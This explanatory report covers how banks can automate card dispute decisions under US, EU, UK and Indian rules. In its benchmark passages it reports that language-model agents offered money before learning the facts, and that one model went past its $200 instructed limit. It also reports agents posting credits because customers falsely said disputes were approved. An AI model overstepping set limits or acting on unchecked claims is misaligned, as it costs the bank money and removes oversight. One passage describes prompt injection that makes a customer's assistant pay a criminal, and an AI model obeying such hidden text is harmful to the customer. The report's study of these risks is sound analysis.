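Federal Reserve examiners have found banks that wrongly apply the 60-day deadline for error notices to the liability limits as well, according to the Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*. A customer who reports on day 70 loses the right to the investigation timetable and provisional credit, but the limits on her liability still apply. A bank that programs its rules engine to refuse every claim older than 60 days will repeat this mistake on each late claim and overcharge some customers.

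If a dispute reaches court, the U.S. Code's *§ 1693g. Consumer liability* requires the bank to prove that the payment was authorised. The bank would therefore lose if the evidence were evenly balanced, and this should affect how it treats a claim when the investigator can't tell whether the customer made the payment.

### Credit cards

Under Regulation Z, the customer must give written notice, though the bank may accept it electronically. The bank must acknowledge the notice within 30 days, unless it has already resolved the dispute, and must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is sooner. The bank doesn't owe provisional credit, because the customer usually hasn't paid yet. The customer can withhold the disputed amount, and the bank may not try to collect it or report her as delinquent for not paying it.

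A bank that misses the final deadline generally has to credit the disputed amount. It also can't take back a credit after the deadline, even if it later obtains proof that the customer was wrong. The same rules apply to a bank that rejects the claim in time but never sends the customer its reasons. The asymmetry is therefore stronger than for debit cards, because a bank that does nothing generally has to pay.

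Regulation Z also covers goods that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. A bank may refuse a claim of non-delivery only if it investigates and determines that the merchant delivered or sent the goods. If the merchant produces no proof of delivery, the bank can't side with the merchant by default. This rule does not cover complaints about the quality of goods that the customer accepted.

The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* caps a customer's liability for unauthorised use at $50. If a criminal uses only the card number online, the customer owes nothing. She keeps this protection even if she never sends a written notice. The issuer can avoid investigating by not charging her. If it sues her, the statute reproduced by OpenJurist requires it to show that the use was authorised.

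### The EU and the UK

In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires a customer to report an unauthorised payment without undue delay and within 13 months of the debit (Article 71). The bank must then refund her by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them in writing to the national authority (Article 73).

So an American bank may pay before investigating, while a European bank usually must. The European bank can still contest the claim, but under Article 72 it must prove that the customer authorised the payment, and its record of the card being used is not necessarily enough. This makes automated refusal difficult, because the evidence that software can fetch in one day is mainly the login and authentication record, which may not be enough alone. One day is also too short for much human investigation.

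European customers have less protection than American customers if they are careless. Article 74 normally limits a customer's loss from a lost or stolen card to €50, but a grossly negligent customer bears the whole loss. European banks therefore have a reason that American banks lack for examining the customer's behaviour.

PSD2 is due to be replaced. The European Commission proposed a new Payment Services Regulation in 2023, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. The regulation includes a transition period, so PSD2 still governs current claims. Under the Commission's draft, a bank that suspects its customer of fraud would have ten business days to refund the customer or justify its refusal.

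The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 follow PSD2 closely, with the same next-day refund but a limit of £35 instead of €50. For credit cards, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act also makes the lender jointly liable with the merchant for many purchases costing between £100 and £30,000.

| | US debit card | US credit card | EU card payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying without investigating | Allowed | Allowed | Usually required |
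| Time before a refusal | 10 business days, or 45 to 90 days with provisional credit | Two billing cycles, at most 90 days | One business day, unless the bank reports suspected fraud |
| Usual limit on the customer's loss after a prompt report of a stolen card | $50 | $50 | €50, but no limit after gross negligence |
| Who must prove authorisation | Bank | Bank | Bank |

### What counts as a reasonable investigation

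Neither American regulation defines a reasonable investigation. For debit cards, the CFPB expects at least a reasonable review of the relevant information in the bank's own records. Its credit card commentary lists steps that may be appropriate, such as comparing the purchase with the customer's earlier ones and the delivery address with her home address. The bank can also ask for documents, a signed statement or a police report if one exists, and ask what she knows about whoever used the card.

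A fair working definition is that the bank considers the evidence relevant to the particular claim, including the customer's own account of what happened, is open to finding in her favour, and can give reasons for its decision.

A bank's own records are sometimes enough to investigate a dispute, but usually not one over a card purchase. Regulation E allows a bank to check only its own records when it has no agreement with the third party involved, and the CFPB counts an agreement to honour a card as such an agreement. For a purchase at a merchant's terminal, the bank has to verify the payment details, for example by asking for the sales receipt, so a program that can search only the bank's database can't finish every investigation.

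A fraud score might be enough to decide a claim. A predictive model can compare purchases, addresses and locations for every claim, which an employee with a long queue might not have time to do. If the law allows an employee to weigh these facts, it arguably allows a program to do so too.

A model's score describes claims that resemble the customer's. Suppose a bank refuses every claim that its model rates at least 90% likely to be false. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, up to one in ten of the refused customers is telling the truth, and the bank has not looked for evidence that would distinguish them from the rest. In a 2019 order, the CFPB found that a bank had not investigated reasonably when it summarily refused customers because they had dealt with the same merchant before. The bank had ignored other evidence, including the customers' own statements. A score built from many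 facts is better evidence than one earlier purchase, but a bank that looks at nothing else makes much the same mistake. It would also struggle to explain the refusal, since "our model rated your claim 0.93" gives the customer nothing to check.

The same problem arises when a bank loses a chargeback under Visa's rule on matching earlier payments. A device match is much stronger evidence than a previous purchase alone. But the CFPB says that less protective network rules don't reduce what a bank owes under Regulation E, so software can't copy the network's result into a letter to the customer.

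For credit cards, at least, a bank may not automatically refuse a claim solely because the customer failed to send something it asked for. Her failure to respond can justify ending the investigation if the bank otherwise has no knowledge of facts confirming her claim. An automated rule that closes a case whenever an upload is 14 days late is therefore unlawful. The software has to check the bank's records first, and closing the case may be lawful if it finds nothing there to support her claim.

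The hardest question is whether a language model's interpretation of the customer's story can justify a refusal. The bank in the 2019 order ignored what customers told it, so there is a good argument for using a model that can process every word of a long, muddled complaint and prompt the customer to fill in the gaps. Sometimes the customer's own words settle the matter. If she gave her son the card to buy petrol and he also bought a $60 game, she is liable, because CFPB (2016) makes a customer fully liable when someone she gave the card to exceeds his authority, until she tells the bank. If he took the card from her bag without permission, she has a claim. The model therefore has to distinguish "gave" from "took", and prompt her for that detail when she has used neither word.

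A model's assessment that a customer's story is unlikely is much weaker evidence. Honest people forget dates and contradict themselves, and a practised fraudster can tell a consistent story, perhaps with the help of another language model. Employees misjudge credibility too. Apparent inconsistency is a reason to look for a delivery record, but a bank that refuses a claim on that impression alone has very little evidence to prove its case.

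Software can therefore carry out a reasonable investigation if it finds the evidence, considers the customer's response to it and records its reasons. If the investigation is inconclusive, the burden of proof makes it safer to pay the claim or pass it to an employee who can find out more.

### When the customer's own AI agent made the payment

Most of these rules assume that either the customer or somebody else made the payment. An AI agent that a customer uses on her own account is hard to classify as either.

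Suppose a customer gives an AI assistant her bank login and tells it to buy running shoes for less than $100, and it buys a $400 pair. Under Regulation E, a payment is unauthorised if a person other than the customer starts it without actual authority and she gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes payments started by a person to whom she gave the card or login, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

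She will probably lose this claim however a court classifies the assistant. If the assistant, or the company running it, counts as a person, she gave that person her login, and the petrol-and-game rule applies. If the assistant is only a tool, she made the payment herself. She has a better claim against the company that supplied the assistant, or against the shop for a refund.

Now suppose a criminal breaks into that company's computers, steals her login and spends $400. The CFPB's FAQs treat the payment as unauthorised in a nearly identical case, where a criminal hacks a merchant or lender and gets account details that a customer had shared with it. The FAQs are guidance, not regulation, but the official commentary also treats a payment as unauthorised if the person making it obtained the means of access through fraud. The same answer probably applies when the hacked business supplies an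 AI assistant.

The difficult case, prompt injection, lies between these. A criminal hides text on a web page, and the customer's assistant reads it as an instruction and sends $400 to the criminal's shop. The bank can argue that the assistant had her permission to use the login and that the criminal never had it. Regulation E generally doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised when a customer is tricked into sending it herself, and the bank can argue that the same should apply when her assistant is tricked. The customer can answer that she never saw the trick, got nothing, and didn't authorise a payment to a stranger, while a criminal controlled the payment from start to finish. Both arguments are reasonable. The National Law Review (2026) reports that regulators have indicated that the law on authorisation may need clarifying for autonomous software.

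Under Regulation Z, a credit card payment is not unauthorised if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which is broader than the actual authority in Regulation E. A bank could argue that an assistant holding the customer's stored card details appeared to have her permission, though whether that is right would depend on state law. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* discusses how a merchant can prove that the cardholder authorised a payment made by her agent.

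A bank's dispute software may not be able to tell the $400 shoe purchase from the payment made with a stolen login. As the National Law Review points out, an agent that logs in with the customer's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank. The assistant's supplier holds the useful evidence, which is in the assistant's instructions and logs. A fraud model trained on the bank's own data may rate all three payments as normal.

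### The banks' new terms

Several large American banks have tried to settle the question by contract. On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said that the bank would not allow outside agents to act inside customer accounts. He warned customers who use them of a "liability transfer", according to More, in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*. Under Chase's new Digital Services Agreement, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. More reports that the agreement took effect on 27 October, while the National Law Review gives the date as 1 January 2027.

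Citigroup changed its terms in November, and PNC and Citizens made similar changes. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citigroup's customers are responsible even if their AI agent is hacked. The new terms don't apply to Citigroup's own AI tools. Bank of America and Ally Bank have warned customers.

Under terms that took effect on 24 November, Wells Fargo may treat an agent's requests as if they came directly from the customer, according to its notice *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). Realtid's *Bankerna* reports that the full terms also require a customer to withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep proof that she did so and show it if asked, and that she remains responsible until she tells the bank.

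These terms can't override the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E. Under the U.S. Code's *§1693l. Waiver of rights* (2024), no agreement with a consumer may waive a right that the Act gives her. The commentary adds that no agreement may raise her liability for an unauthorised payment above the regulation's limits.

The banks can answer that the statute protects customers against unauthorised payments, and that the terms can be read as a record of what the customer authorised. People can give an agent as much authority as they like, and a customer who hands over her password after a clear warning has arguably given it a great deal. This argument holds for the $400 shoes, where the regulation already puts the loss on her.

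It works badly when a criminal steals the login from the assistant, because she authorised the assistant and not the criminal. If a bank could make the criminal's payment authorised by calling it that in a standard contract, it could do the same for any theft, and the ban on waivers would have no effect. She may have broken the bank's rules by sharing her password, but American law doesn't let the bank increase her liability for carelessness.

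| What happened | Under terms like Citigroup's | Under Regulation E |
|---|---|---|
| The agent spends more than she allowed | Customer bears the loss | Customer bears the loss until she tells the bank to stop |
| Hidden text makes the agent pay a criminal | Customer bears the loss | Unsettled |
| A criminal steals her login from the agent's supplier | Customer bears the loss | Bank bears the loss, subject to the usual limits |

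Wells Fargo's demand for proof is also only partly consistent with the regulation. The bank is right that the customer stays responsible until she notifies it, even if she has already told the assistant to stop. But she can notify the bank by phone, and the bank has the burden of proving that a later payment was authorised. The terms can't move that burden to a customer who failed to save a screenshot. Realtid repeats a question from Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, about what happens if the customer can prove that she told the agent to stop and it carries on anyway. Under Regulation E, the answer depends mainly on whether she had also told the bank.

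Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that the warnings do not automatically override federal consumer protection law. A bank that automates disputes can still overlook this, because its own contract is the easiest text to turn into a rule. A program that refuses every claim mentioning an AI agent would correctly refuse the claim about the shoes but wrongly refuse the one about the stolen login, without investigating either.

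## Limits on amount, confidence and frequency

A bank that lets software pay claims without an employee sets limits on which claims it can pay. The software acts alone on cases that fall within every limit and escalates the rest to an employee. *Dispute resolution in banking*, by the supplier EXL, describes automated decisions operating within "defined financial thresholds, risk limits, and policy constraints" but gives no figures. Banks rarely publish their limits either, perhaps because customers could exploit them.

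### Seven kinds of limit

The settings in this table are only illustrations.

| Limit | Example setting | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per case | $100 | One expensive mistake |
| Running total per customer | $150 in 12 months | Many small false claims from one person |
| Number of claims | Three in 12 months | Habitual disputing, and problems that recur because nobody has looked into them |
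| Model score | Under a 10% estimated chance that the claim is false | Paying a suspicious claim because it is small |
| Dispute type | Duplicate charges and wrong amounts only | Software judging questions that records can't settle |
| Customer circumstances | An employee for anyone who mentions hardship or bereavement | Mistakes that a customer can't absorb or contest |
| Daily cap across the bank | $50,000 | One fault, or one organised fraud, repeated across thousands of accounts |

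An amount limit does little on its own. If a bank's only rule is to pay any claim under $100, a customer who makes five false claims of $95 collects $475. A limit on the customer's running total stops this, but only if the total includes every loss the bank absorbs. In Lithic's *The Dispute Object*, technical documentation for card programmes, a write-off means that the programme takes the loss and the cardholder keeps the provisional credit. One dispute can have several partial write-offs at different stages, so a total that counts only closed cases could miss some of these losses.

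The bank also has to count claims by customer rather than by card number. Mattei and van Wezel (2025) point out in *When Customers Become Fraudsters*, a report for Datos Insights, that a bank commonly issues a new card number after a fraud claim. If the bank counts by card number, the count restarts with each new number.

Limits by dispute type work best where another company's records settle the question. The National Payments Corporation of India runs UPI, the country's system for instant payments between bank accounts. Its circular *Auto acceptance & rejection of chargeback basis the TCC & Returns* (2025) covers chargebacks that a program can accept or reject by checking whether the receiving bank has confirmed the credit or returned the money. These records would not show whether a product, such as a sofa, matched its description.

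A daily cap is a crude safeguard that will sometimes stop the software when the bank needs it most, such as during a surge of honest claims after a data breach at a merchant. Legal deadlines still apply, so the bank needs people who can take over. A dollar cap doesn't limit wrongful refusals, because refusing a claim moves no money. A bank that lets software refuse claims should also cap the number of refusals per day.

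When a claim reaches a limit, the decision should pass from the AI system to a person, but the limit itself should not determine the outcome. Frequent past claims do not establish that the latest one is false, and American law requires a reasonable investigation before a bank refuses a claim.

### Deriving the write-off limit

A bank can work out its write-off limit from the cost of an investigation, *c*, and the share of claims that are valid, *q*. Each claim here is for an amount *A*.

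If the bank pays every claim without looking, each one costs it *A*. If it investigates every claim and pays only the valid ones, the average cost is *c* + *qA*. Paying without investigation is cheaper when

*A* < *c* + *qA*, or equivalently *A* < *c* / (1 − *q*).

*Credit Card Dispute Management* (Riley, 2018) put the cost of handling a dispute at $20 to $25. With *c* = $25 and *q* = 0.9, the limit is $250. Investigating 100 claims of $60 each costs $2,500 and prevents ten false payments, worth $600 in total. If the claims are for $250 each, the ten false payments total $2,500, so the bank is indifferent between investigating the claims and paying them automatically.

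The limit is proportional to the cost of investigating. Mastercard's newer estimate of about $10 per dispute would give a limit of $100. If software gathered the evidence for $5, the limit would be $50. A bank that automates its investigations should therefore lower its write-off limit. Otherwise it will pay false claims that it could now detect cheaply.

The value of *q* matters even more and is hard to know. In Mattei and van Wezel's survey, first-party fraud made up 14% of the chargebacks that 18 financial institutions filed. If every other claim were valid, *q* would be 0.86 and the limit $179. Merchants put the share at 21%, which would lower the limit to $119. The researchers think the merchants' figure is closer to the truth because merchants can see the buyer's device and delivery address. But both figures describe chargebacks, and banks write off many small claims without filing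 one.

A bank can't learn *q* from the claims it writes off, because it never finds out which of them were false, so it has to investigate a random sample. Suppose it gets 10,000 claims under the limit and investigates 200 of them, at a cost of $5,000. If 90% of the sample is valid, the true share of valid claims is probably between 86% and 94%. The bank can then estimate its write-off limit only roughly, at between about $180 and about $420.

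### Dropping the assumptions

The formula is right only if an investigation finds every false claim and the bank recovers the same amount through chargebacks whether or not it investigates, and neither assumption is very realistic.

If investigators detect only a share *d* of the false claims, the limit becomes *c* / (*d*(1 − *q*)). At *d* = 0.5 it doubles to $500, because each $25 investigation prevents half as much loss on average. Some banks would do better to improve their investigations than to pay more claims without investigating them.

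Investigators also refuse some valid claims. If they refuse 5% of valid claims and the bank counts the unpaid money as a saving, the limit falls to $172 and careless investigation looks profitable. The bank shouldn't count this money as a saving, because it still owes it to customers.

Chargebacks can change the limit more than either of these. Suppose a bank that investigates also files chargebacks and recovers a share *r* of what it pays on valid claims, while a bank that writes claims off recovers nothing. Paying without investigation is then cheaper only for claims below *c* / (1 − *q*(1 − *r*)). This limit is $45 if the bank recovers half, and $25, the cost of the work, if it recovers everything.

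Treasury Prime's *Cardholder disputes*, a guide for companies that offer cards through partner banks, describes a rule similar to this last case. Submitting a dispute to the card network has a fixed cost, so when the disputed amount is lower than that cost, it can make sense to credit the customer and absorb the loss. The guide calls these disputes "de minimis" and gives no dollar figure.

The limit instead rises to $500 if software files a chargeback on every claim it pays, without investigating any, assuming the bank recovers half the money on valid and false claims alike and filing costs nothing extra. False claims then cost the bank half as much, and merchants bear the other half. This is a serious temptation for a bank because, as Mattei and van Wezel note, most first-party fraud involves online purchases and the card networks make merchants liable for fraud on those.

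| Assumption, with *c* = $25 and *q* = 0.9 | Write-off limit |
|---|---|
| Perfect investigation, same recovery either way | $250 |
| Investigators miss half of the false claims | $500 |
| The bank also counts wrongful refusals (5% of valid claims) as savings | $172, with no false claims missed |
| Writing off gives up chargebacks that recover half of valid payments | $45 |
| Writing off gives up chargebacks that recover all of them | $25 |
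| The bank recovers half of every payment without investigating | $500 |

The formula also leaves out how a quick refund affects customer loyalty. In Javelin's survey of 100 American issuers for Mastercard, 76% saw customers use their cards more after winning a dispute that didn't involve fraud, and 27% saw customers use them less after losing one. This gives banks a commercial reason to be generous. But the survey compares customers who won with customers who lost, so it doesn't measure what a bank gains by paying a valid claim today instead of in three weeks.

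### When customers learn the limit

If some customers notice that the bank always refunds small amounts, they will make more false claims below the write-off limit, and *q* will fall. At *q* = 0.7, the limit drops from $250 to $83.

If a bank doesn't notice the change and 30 of 100 claims for $240 are false, it pays out $7,200 that it doesn't owe to avoid $2,500 of investigations. The average value of *q* may not reveal the problem, because false claims will probably cluster near the top of the permitted range. Suppose 1,000 claims fall under the limit and 90% are valid, but 30 of the 50 claims between $240 and $250 are false. For those 50, *q* is 0.4 and the break-even amount is $42, so the bank should investigate them even though the formula is correct on average.

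The fall to 0.7 is hypothetical, because no study cited here measured *q* before and after a bank introduced a limit. There is better evidence that people learn how disputes work. Mattei and van Wezel trace the growth of first-party fraud to online shopping, where customers found that disputes were easy to win, and to the pandemic, when posts on how to dispute a payment spread on social media. The Paypers' *Friendly fraud isn't so friendly* describes similar advice, often prompted by real frustration, that presents disputing as routine and low-risk.

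Their consumer survey covered more than 2,200 people. Roughly 10% of those in the US and the UK, and 16% in Singapore, admitted disputing a payment they knew was genuine. These are shares of people, not claims, and some respondents presumably lied. Another 12% of Americans said they had disputed a genuine payment by mistake. The formula treats a mistaken claim like a dishonest one, but a bank can deal with many mistakes cheaply by showing the customer what she bought before opening a claim.

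Datos Insights estimates 30.6 million cases of first-party fraud worldwide in 2025, with losses of $3.9 billion, or about $128 a case. A false claim of that size would pass under a limit of $250 but not one of $83. Lowering the limit might therefore stop a good deal of fraud, unless the people responsible claimed less. The software could still handle many disputes under the lower limit. In Chargebacks911's *2024 Cardholder Dispute Index*, a survey by a company that sells chargeback services, customers reported an average dispute of $76. A limit of $250 is more than three times that average, so it restricts the software little.

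Banks can slow this learning. Treasury Prime's template letter for a de minimis refund has the same wording as its letter to customers who won a full dispute without receiving a provisional credit, so customers can't tell from the letter that the bank didn't investigate. Investigating claims at random also helps, because no claim amount is then certain to succeed, and the bank needs these investigations anyway to estimate *q*.

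### Score cut-offs

With a predictive model, the bank can replace the average *q* with an estimate, *p*, of the probability that a particular claim is false. Paying without investigation is then cheaper when *pA* < *c*, or *p* < *c*/*A*. With *c* = $25, software could pay a $60 claim if *p* is below 0.42, a $250 claim if it is below 0.10, and a $900 claim only if it is below 0.03. A single cut-off for *p* would be too strict on small claims or too loose on large ones.

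This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the claims scored 0.10 really are false. Models are trained on past decisions, so if employees used to refuse honest claims of a certain type, those claims are labelled false in the training data. The model may then score similar honest claims as very likely false. Investigating a random sample of claims can reveal such errors, provided the investigators don't see the score first.

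Suppose a bank gets 1,000 claims of $60 each, 100 of them false. It considers letting the model refuse every claim that scores at or above a cut-off and pay the rest. These invented results are typical of a fairly good model.

| Refuse at or above | False claims paid | Valid claims refused | Share of refused customers telling the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 62 | 2 | 5% |

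If the bank raises the cut-off to 0.9, it wrongly refuses 18 fewer honest customers but pays 32 more false claims. It pays out $3,000 more in total, of which it owed $1,080 to the honest customers. If it chose the cut-off that minimised its payments, it would count withholding that $1,080 at the lower cut-off as a saving.

The bank can use 0.5 as the threshold for investigating claims instead of refusing them. It then spends $2,250 investigating 90 claims and can stop up to $4,200 of false payments. Twenty honest customers have to wait, but they lose nothing if the investigators decide their claims correctly.

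A bank can use cost alone to set the score below which it pays a claim, because it risks only its own money. Refusing claims above a set score needs more justification, because the customer bears any mistake and the score adds no fact about her particular claim. A high score is a good reason to look for evidence, but the decision to refuse should depend on what the bank finds. A claim that scored 0.95 should still succeed if the merchant can't show a delivery or a matching device.

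A language model's stated confidence, such as "90% sure", is less reliable than a tested score. A bank would have to compare many such statements with the actual outcomes before using them in the formula.

### Agents with $200 to give away

Banks don't publish how their agents behave near a limit, but a benchmark exists for other industries. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ServiceBench, a set of 2,500 simulated complaints based on real ones posted on X. The complaints are against airlines, hotels, restaurants, retailers, and ride-hailing and delivery companies. One language model plays the customer and reveals the story gradually, while another plays the company's agent.

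The agent can offer refunds and compensation if the records support them. It can also offer up to $200 per case in "goodwill", a voucher or credit given as an apology. The researchers chose $200 to approximate what front-line employees may give. The agent's instructions include this limit and a requirement to start with the lowest reasonable amount.

| Model | Average goodwill, airlines | Average goodwill, restaurants | Conversations with an offer in the first reply | Share of the customer's story known at the first offer |
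|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | $97 | $21 | 92% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | $69 | $11 | 63% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $70 | $12 | 31% | 26% |

The averages are well under $200, and most models offered more for serious failures than for minor ones. The timing is more worrying, because all three models typically offered money when they knew about a quarter of the facts or less. Ng and colleagues conclude that the agents use early payments as an easy way to close a complaint. When given the full story at the start, the agents handled complaints better and offered moderately more money. So the fault was that they decided before asking enough questions, not that they were too generous. A bank's agent with the same habit could pay a $90 claim before finding out that the customer has three more claims.

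Offering customers more money did not reliably improve service. DeepSeek-V4-Pro offered 15% less than GPT-5 and scored slightly higher for how fairly it treated the customer, ran the process and settled the complaint. After Ng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of good complaint handling, its average offer fell from $86 to $45, while the share of customers who accepted the outcome rose from 79% to 96%.

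The researchers also varied how the simulated customers behaved. Agents tended to be too passive with passive customers, and very aggressive customers could push them into giving too much. GPT-5's offers also depended on which model played the customer, averaging $36 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $53 with another copy of GPT-5, while the average offers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. In a bank, this would mean that two customers with the same claim could get different amounts because one of them argued better. A bank can avoid this by letting the agent collect the facts and having a rules engine calculate the payment.

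In one published conversation, Qwen3-32B offered $300, exceeding its $200 limit, and then went back to $200. An agent can exceed a limit that exists only in its instructions, so the bank has to enforce the limit in the code that moves the money.

ServiceBench has no banking cases, and without human employees for comparison it can't show whether people would do better. Customers are usually legally entitled to a refund for an unauthorised payment, but not to a goodwill voucher. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, and newer models may ask more questions before they pay.

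### Two claims just under the limit

A customer of the bank in the first table might dispute two online payments on the same day, one of $95 and one of $98. Each is under the $100 limit, but together they come to $193, which is over the $150 limit on the running total. If the software handles them one at a time, it pays the first at once and sends the second to an employee, although the evidence is the same for both.

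Several claims just under a $100 limit look like someone exploiting the limit, but ordinary card theft can look the same. A thief with a stolen number may well make several modest purchases, so the amounts prove little either way. Shops also often charge $99, so a bank that finds many claims just under $100 should first check how many of its customers' undisputed payments fall in the same range.

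The sensible rule is to add up related claims before paying any of them. Payments that share a merchant, a day or a device become one case of $193, which one employee reviews in full. An honest customer waits longer for the $95, but the employee sees the pattern and can replace her card if somebody has stolen the number.

### A repeat claimant with a real problem

A limit based only on the number of claims can make a customer with one unresolved problem look like a habitual disputer. For example, a gym keeps charging a customer $15 a month after he has cancelled, and he disputes each charge. His fourth claim exceeds the limit of three a year because the bank refunded the first three charges without stopping new ones.

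India has tried such limits nationally. Under UPI rules from December 2023, the central dispute system automatically declined an account's 11th chargeback, and the 6th between the same payer and payee. According to Outlook Money's *NPCI's New UPI Chargeback Rules*, the limits were meant to stop abuse but also stalled legitimate disputes, because banks needed special approval to get them through. The limit of five per pair is harsher on someone like the gym customer, because a merchant that repeats a mistake will prompt a series of claims from the same person.

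NPCI relaxed the rule twice. Its *Addendum to OC-184 Modification in UPI chargeback rules and procedures* (2025) exempted fraud claims starting 15 March 2025. A later circular, reproduced by TaxGuru (2025), has let banks override the refusal themselves since 15 July 2025 if they find the dispute genuine. The system checks these overrides only for duplicates, so the customer's bank has to verify the claim. The receiving bank can still contest it within three days for a payment between individuals or 15 days for a payment to a merchant.

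The change from an automatic refusal to a limit that a bank could override by itself took about 19 months. A bank that designs its own limit can allow overrides from the start. It can also count false claims separately from successful ones, so that frequent victims of fraud aren't treated as suspects. Many issuers lack the data for this. Of the issuers in Javelin's survey that don't track how often each customer disputes payments, 67% said they didn't want to inconvenience customers. But an employee who can see that a customer has already made three claims against the same gym can block the next charge, which saves both the customer and the bank from handling another claim.

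### A small sum that matters

Suppose a customer with $70 in her account and rent due on Friday disputes a $60 payment. The claim is trivial to the bank. If the software refunds her immediately because the amount is below the write-off limit, the limit has worked very well for her, probably better than a careful employee with a long queue would have.

A customer's claim can be within the amount limit but outside another limit. If the model gives her $60 claim a score of 0.5, just above the 0.42 cut-off for that amount, the software puts it in the ordinary queue. An American bank may take ten business days before it has to advance her the money, and by then her rent payment may have failed. An amount limit reflects how much money the bank could lose through a mistake, but it is a poor guide to how much a delay could harm the customer.

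A model could make this worse. In Mattei and van Wezel's survey, about half of the people who admitted to a false dispute said they did it because they couldn't afford the purchase. A low balance may so predict false claims, and a model that uses it will send more poor customers to investigators, including honest ones. Discretion also tends to favour richer customers. Javelin describes issuers that, as a courtesy, settle low-value disputes with high-value customers. This makes commercial sense, but it spares the wait for customers who could most easily manage it.

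The bank can compare the disputed amount with the customer's balance and, if the payment has taken most of her money, post the provisional credit the same day, before investigating the claim. If 10% of such claims are false and the bank recovers none of those credits, it loses an average of $6 on a $60 claim. If 30% are false, it loses $18, which is still less than the $25 cost of the investigation.

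## Replacing a card: proving identity and having permission

A request for a new card doesn't dispute a payment, so a bank's limits on refunds don't apply to it. The card costs the bank little, and most people who ask for one have simply lost theirs. But whoever receives the new card can spend any money it gives access to.

In *Bank's identification deficiencies allowed fraudster to get replacement card* (2026), New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme describes how a thief stole the wallet of a customer it calls Joan in November 2025. The wallet held her driving licence and an expired debit card. Two days later someone got a replacement card at a branch, and over three days that person took NZ$37,125 from the accounts of Joan's company. The bank insisted that its staff had followed the identification procedure, but the Scheme found that they had not done so adequately. The bank took more than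 four weeks to return the money, and raised its offer of compensation from $1,000 to $9,000 after Joan complained to the Scheme. Employees made this mistake in person, so any comparison between software and human checks should allow for human error.

In account takeover, a criminal gains control of a genuine customer's account. Victims in the United States filed more than 5,100 complaints about it between January and November 2025, with losses above $262 million, according to the FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025). *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, a summary by the law firm Adams and Reese, gives about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses for the full year. The full-year count is lower than the 11-month count, probably because the FBI classified some complaints differently. Both sets of figures give an average loss of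 over $50,000 per complaint. Most of these criminals get in by impersonating the bank and then wire the money out, so the average is a poor guide to losses through cards.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* records 103,171 cases of "card ID theft" in 2025, in which criminals took over someone's card account or opened one in that person's name. These cases cost £54.0 million, or about £523 each, compared with an average of £132 when a criminal only used stolen card details to buy something remotely.

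### Who is asking, what they may have, and whether the story is true

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation establishes whether that person may have the requested action carried out now. (Card networks also use "authorisation" to mean approving a payment.) A request can pass both checks even if the reason given for it is false.

| Request | Right person? | Allowed now? | True story? |
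|---|---|---|---|
| A thief reports a wallet stolen and asks for a new card | No | No | Yes |
| A customer asks for a card in a country where the bank may not send one | Yes | No | Yes |
| A customer reports her card stolen so that she can disown yesterday's purchases | Yes | Yes | No |

Whoever went into the branch could truthfully have said that Joan's wallet had been stolen. An accurate and detailed story is therefore poor evidence of identity, and a language model's assessment that the story is plausible provides almost no information about who is telling it.

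The opposite problem arises when an employee or a program confirms who a customer is without checking whether she can have what she requests. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5701634*, Miss A, a British customer living abroad, reported an unauthorised withdrawal, and TSB automatically cancelled her debit card. The bank told her by chat that she could change her address and then order a replacement. It is unclear whether an employee or a program wrote the messages. She followed the instructions, but no card came because TSB could not send one to the country she was in, which was under embargo. TSB explained that its "conversational banking" had assumed a UK address. The ombudsman accepted both the cancellation and the refusal to post the card, but awarded her £200 for the months of wrong information.

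Language-model agents also tend to believe what customers tell them about their own accounts. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, built a simulated bank called τ-Banking, where agents serve simulated customers and have to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents. In one task, the agent files a dispute and the system shows that it is under review. The customer then claims that the bank has approved all her disputes and asks for the credits. Many agents posted the credits without checking the disputes' status. Trusting the customer too much accounted for only about 4% of the failures analysed, but it is easy to prevent because the correct status was in the bank's database.

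### Six actions, ranked by how easily the bank can undo them

Replacing a card usually involves several actions, and a check strict enough for the riskiest one would be excessive for the least risky. The table starts with the mistake that is easiest to fix.

| Action | Undoing a mistake | Check that fits | Cost to an honest customer of refusal or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the card | Lift the freeze, in seconds | Very little | A thief goes on spending |
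| Cancel it | Issue another, in days | Ordinary login, and a question about other ways to pay | Small if the card is already frozen |
| Post a new card to the address on file | Cancel it before it arrives | Ordinary login, and no recent change of address | Extra days without a card |
| Post it to a new address | The same, but a criminal may be waiting for it | Strong authentication and a notice to the old contact details | Severe for someone who has just moved or is travelling |
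| Issue a digital card at once | Cancel it, within minutes if at all | Strong authentication on a phone the bank already knows | No way to pay until the post comes |
| Reset the PIN | Reset it again, though nobody can recall cash | Strong authentication, and confirmation that she has the card | No cash, and refusals at some terminals |

A bank can freeze a card on weak evidence, but it should require much stronger evidence to unfreeze one. Even a freeze has side effects. According to *Lost stolen cards*, a help page from the Australian bank St.George, the bank's card lock lasts 15 days and stops every scheduled payment that uses the card number, although direct debits from the account continue. A customer who freezes her card while she searches the house may miss an insurance payment charged to it.

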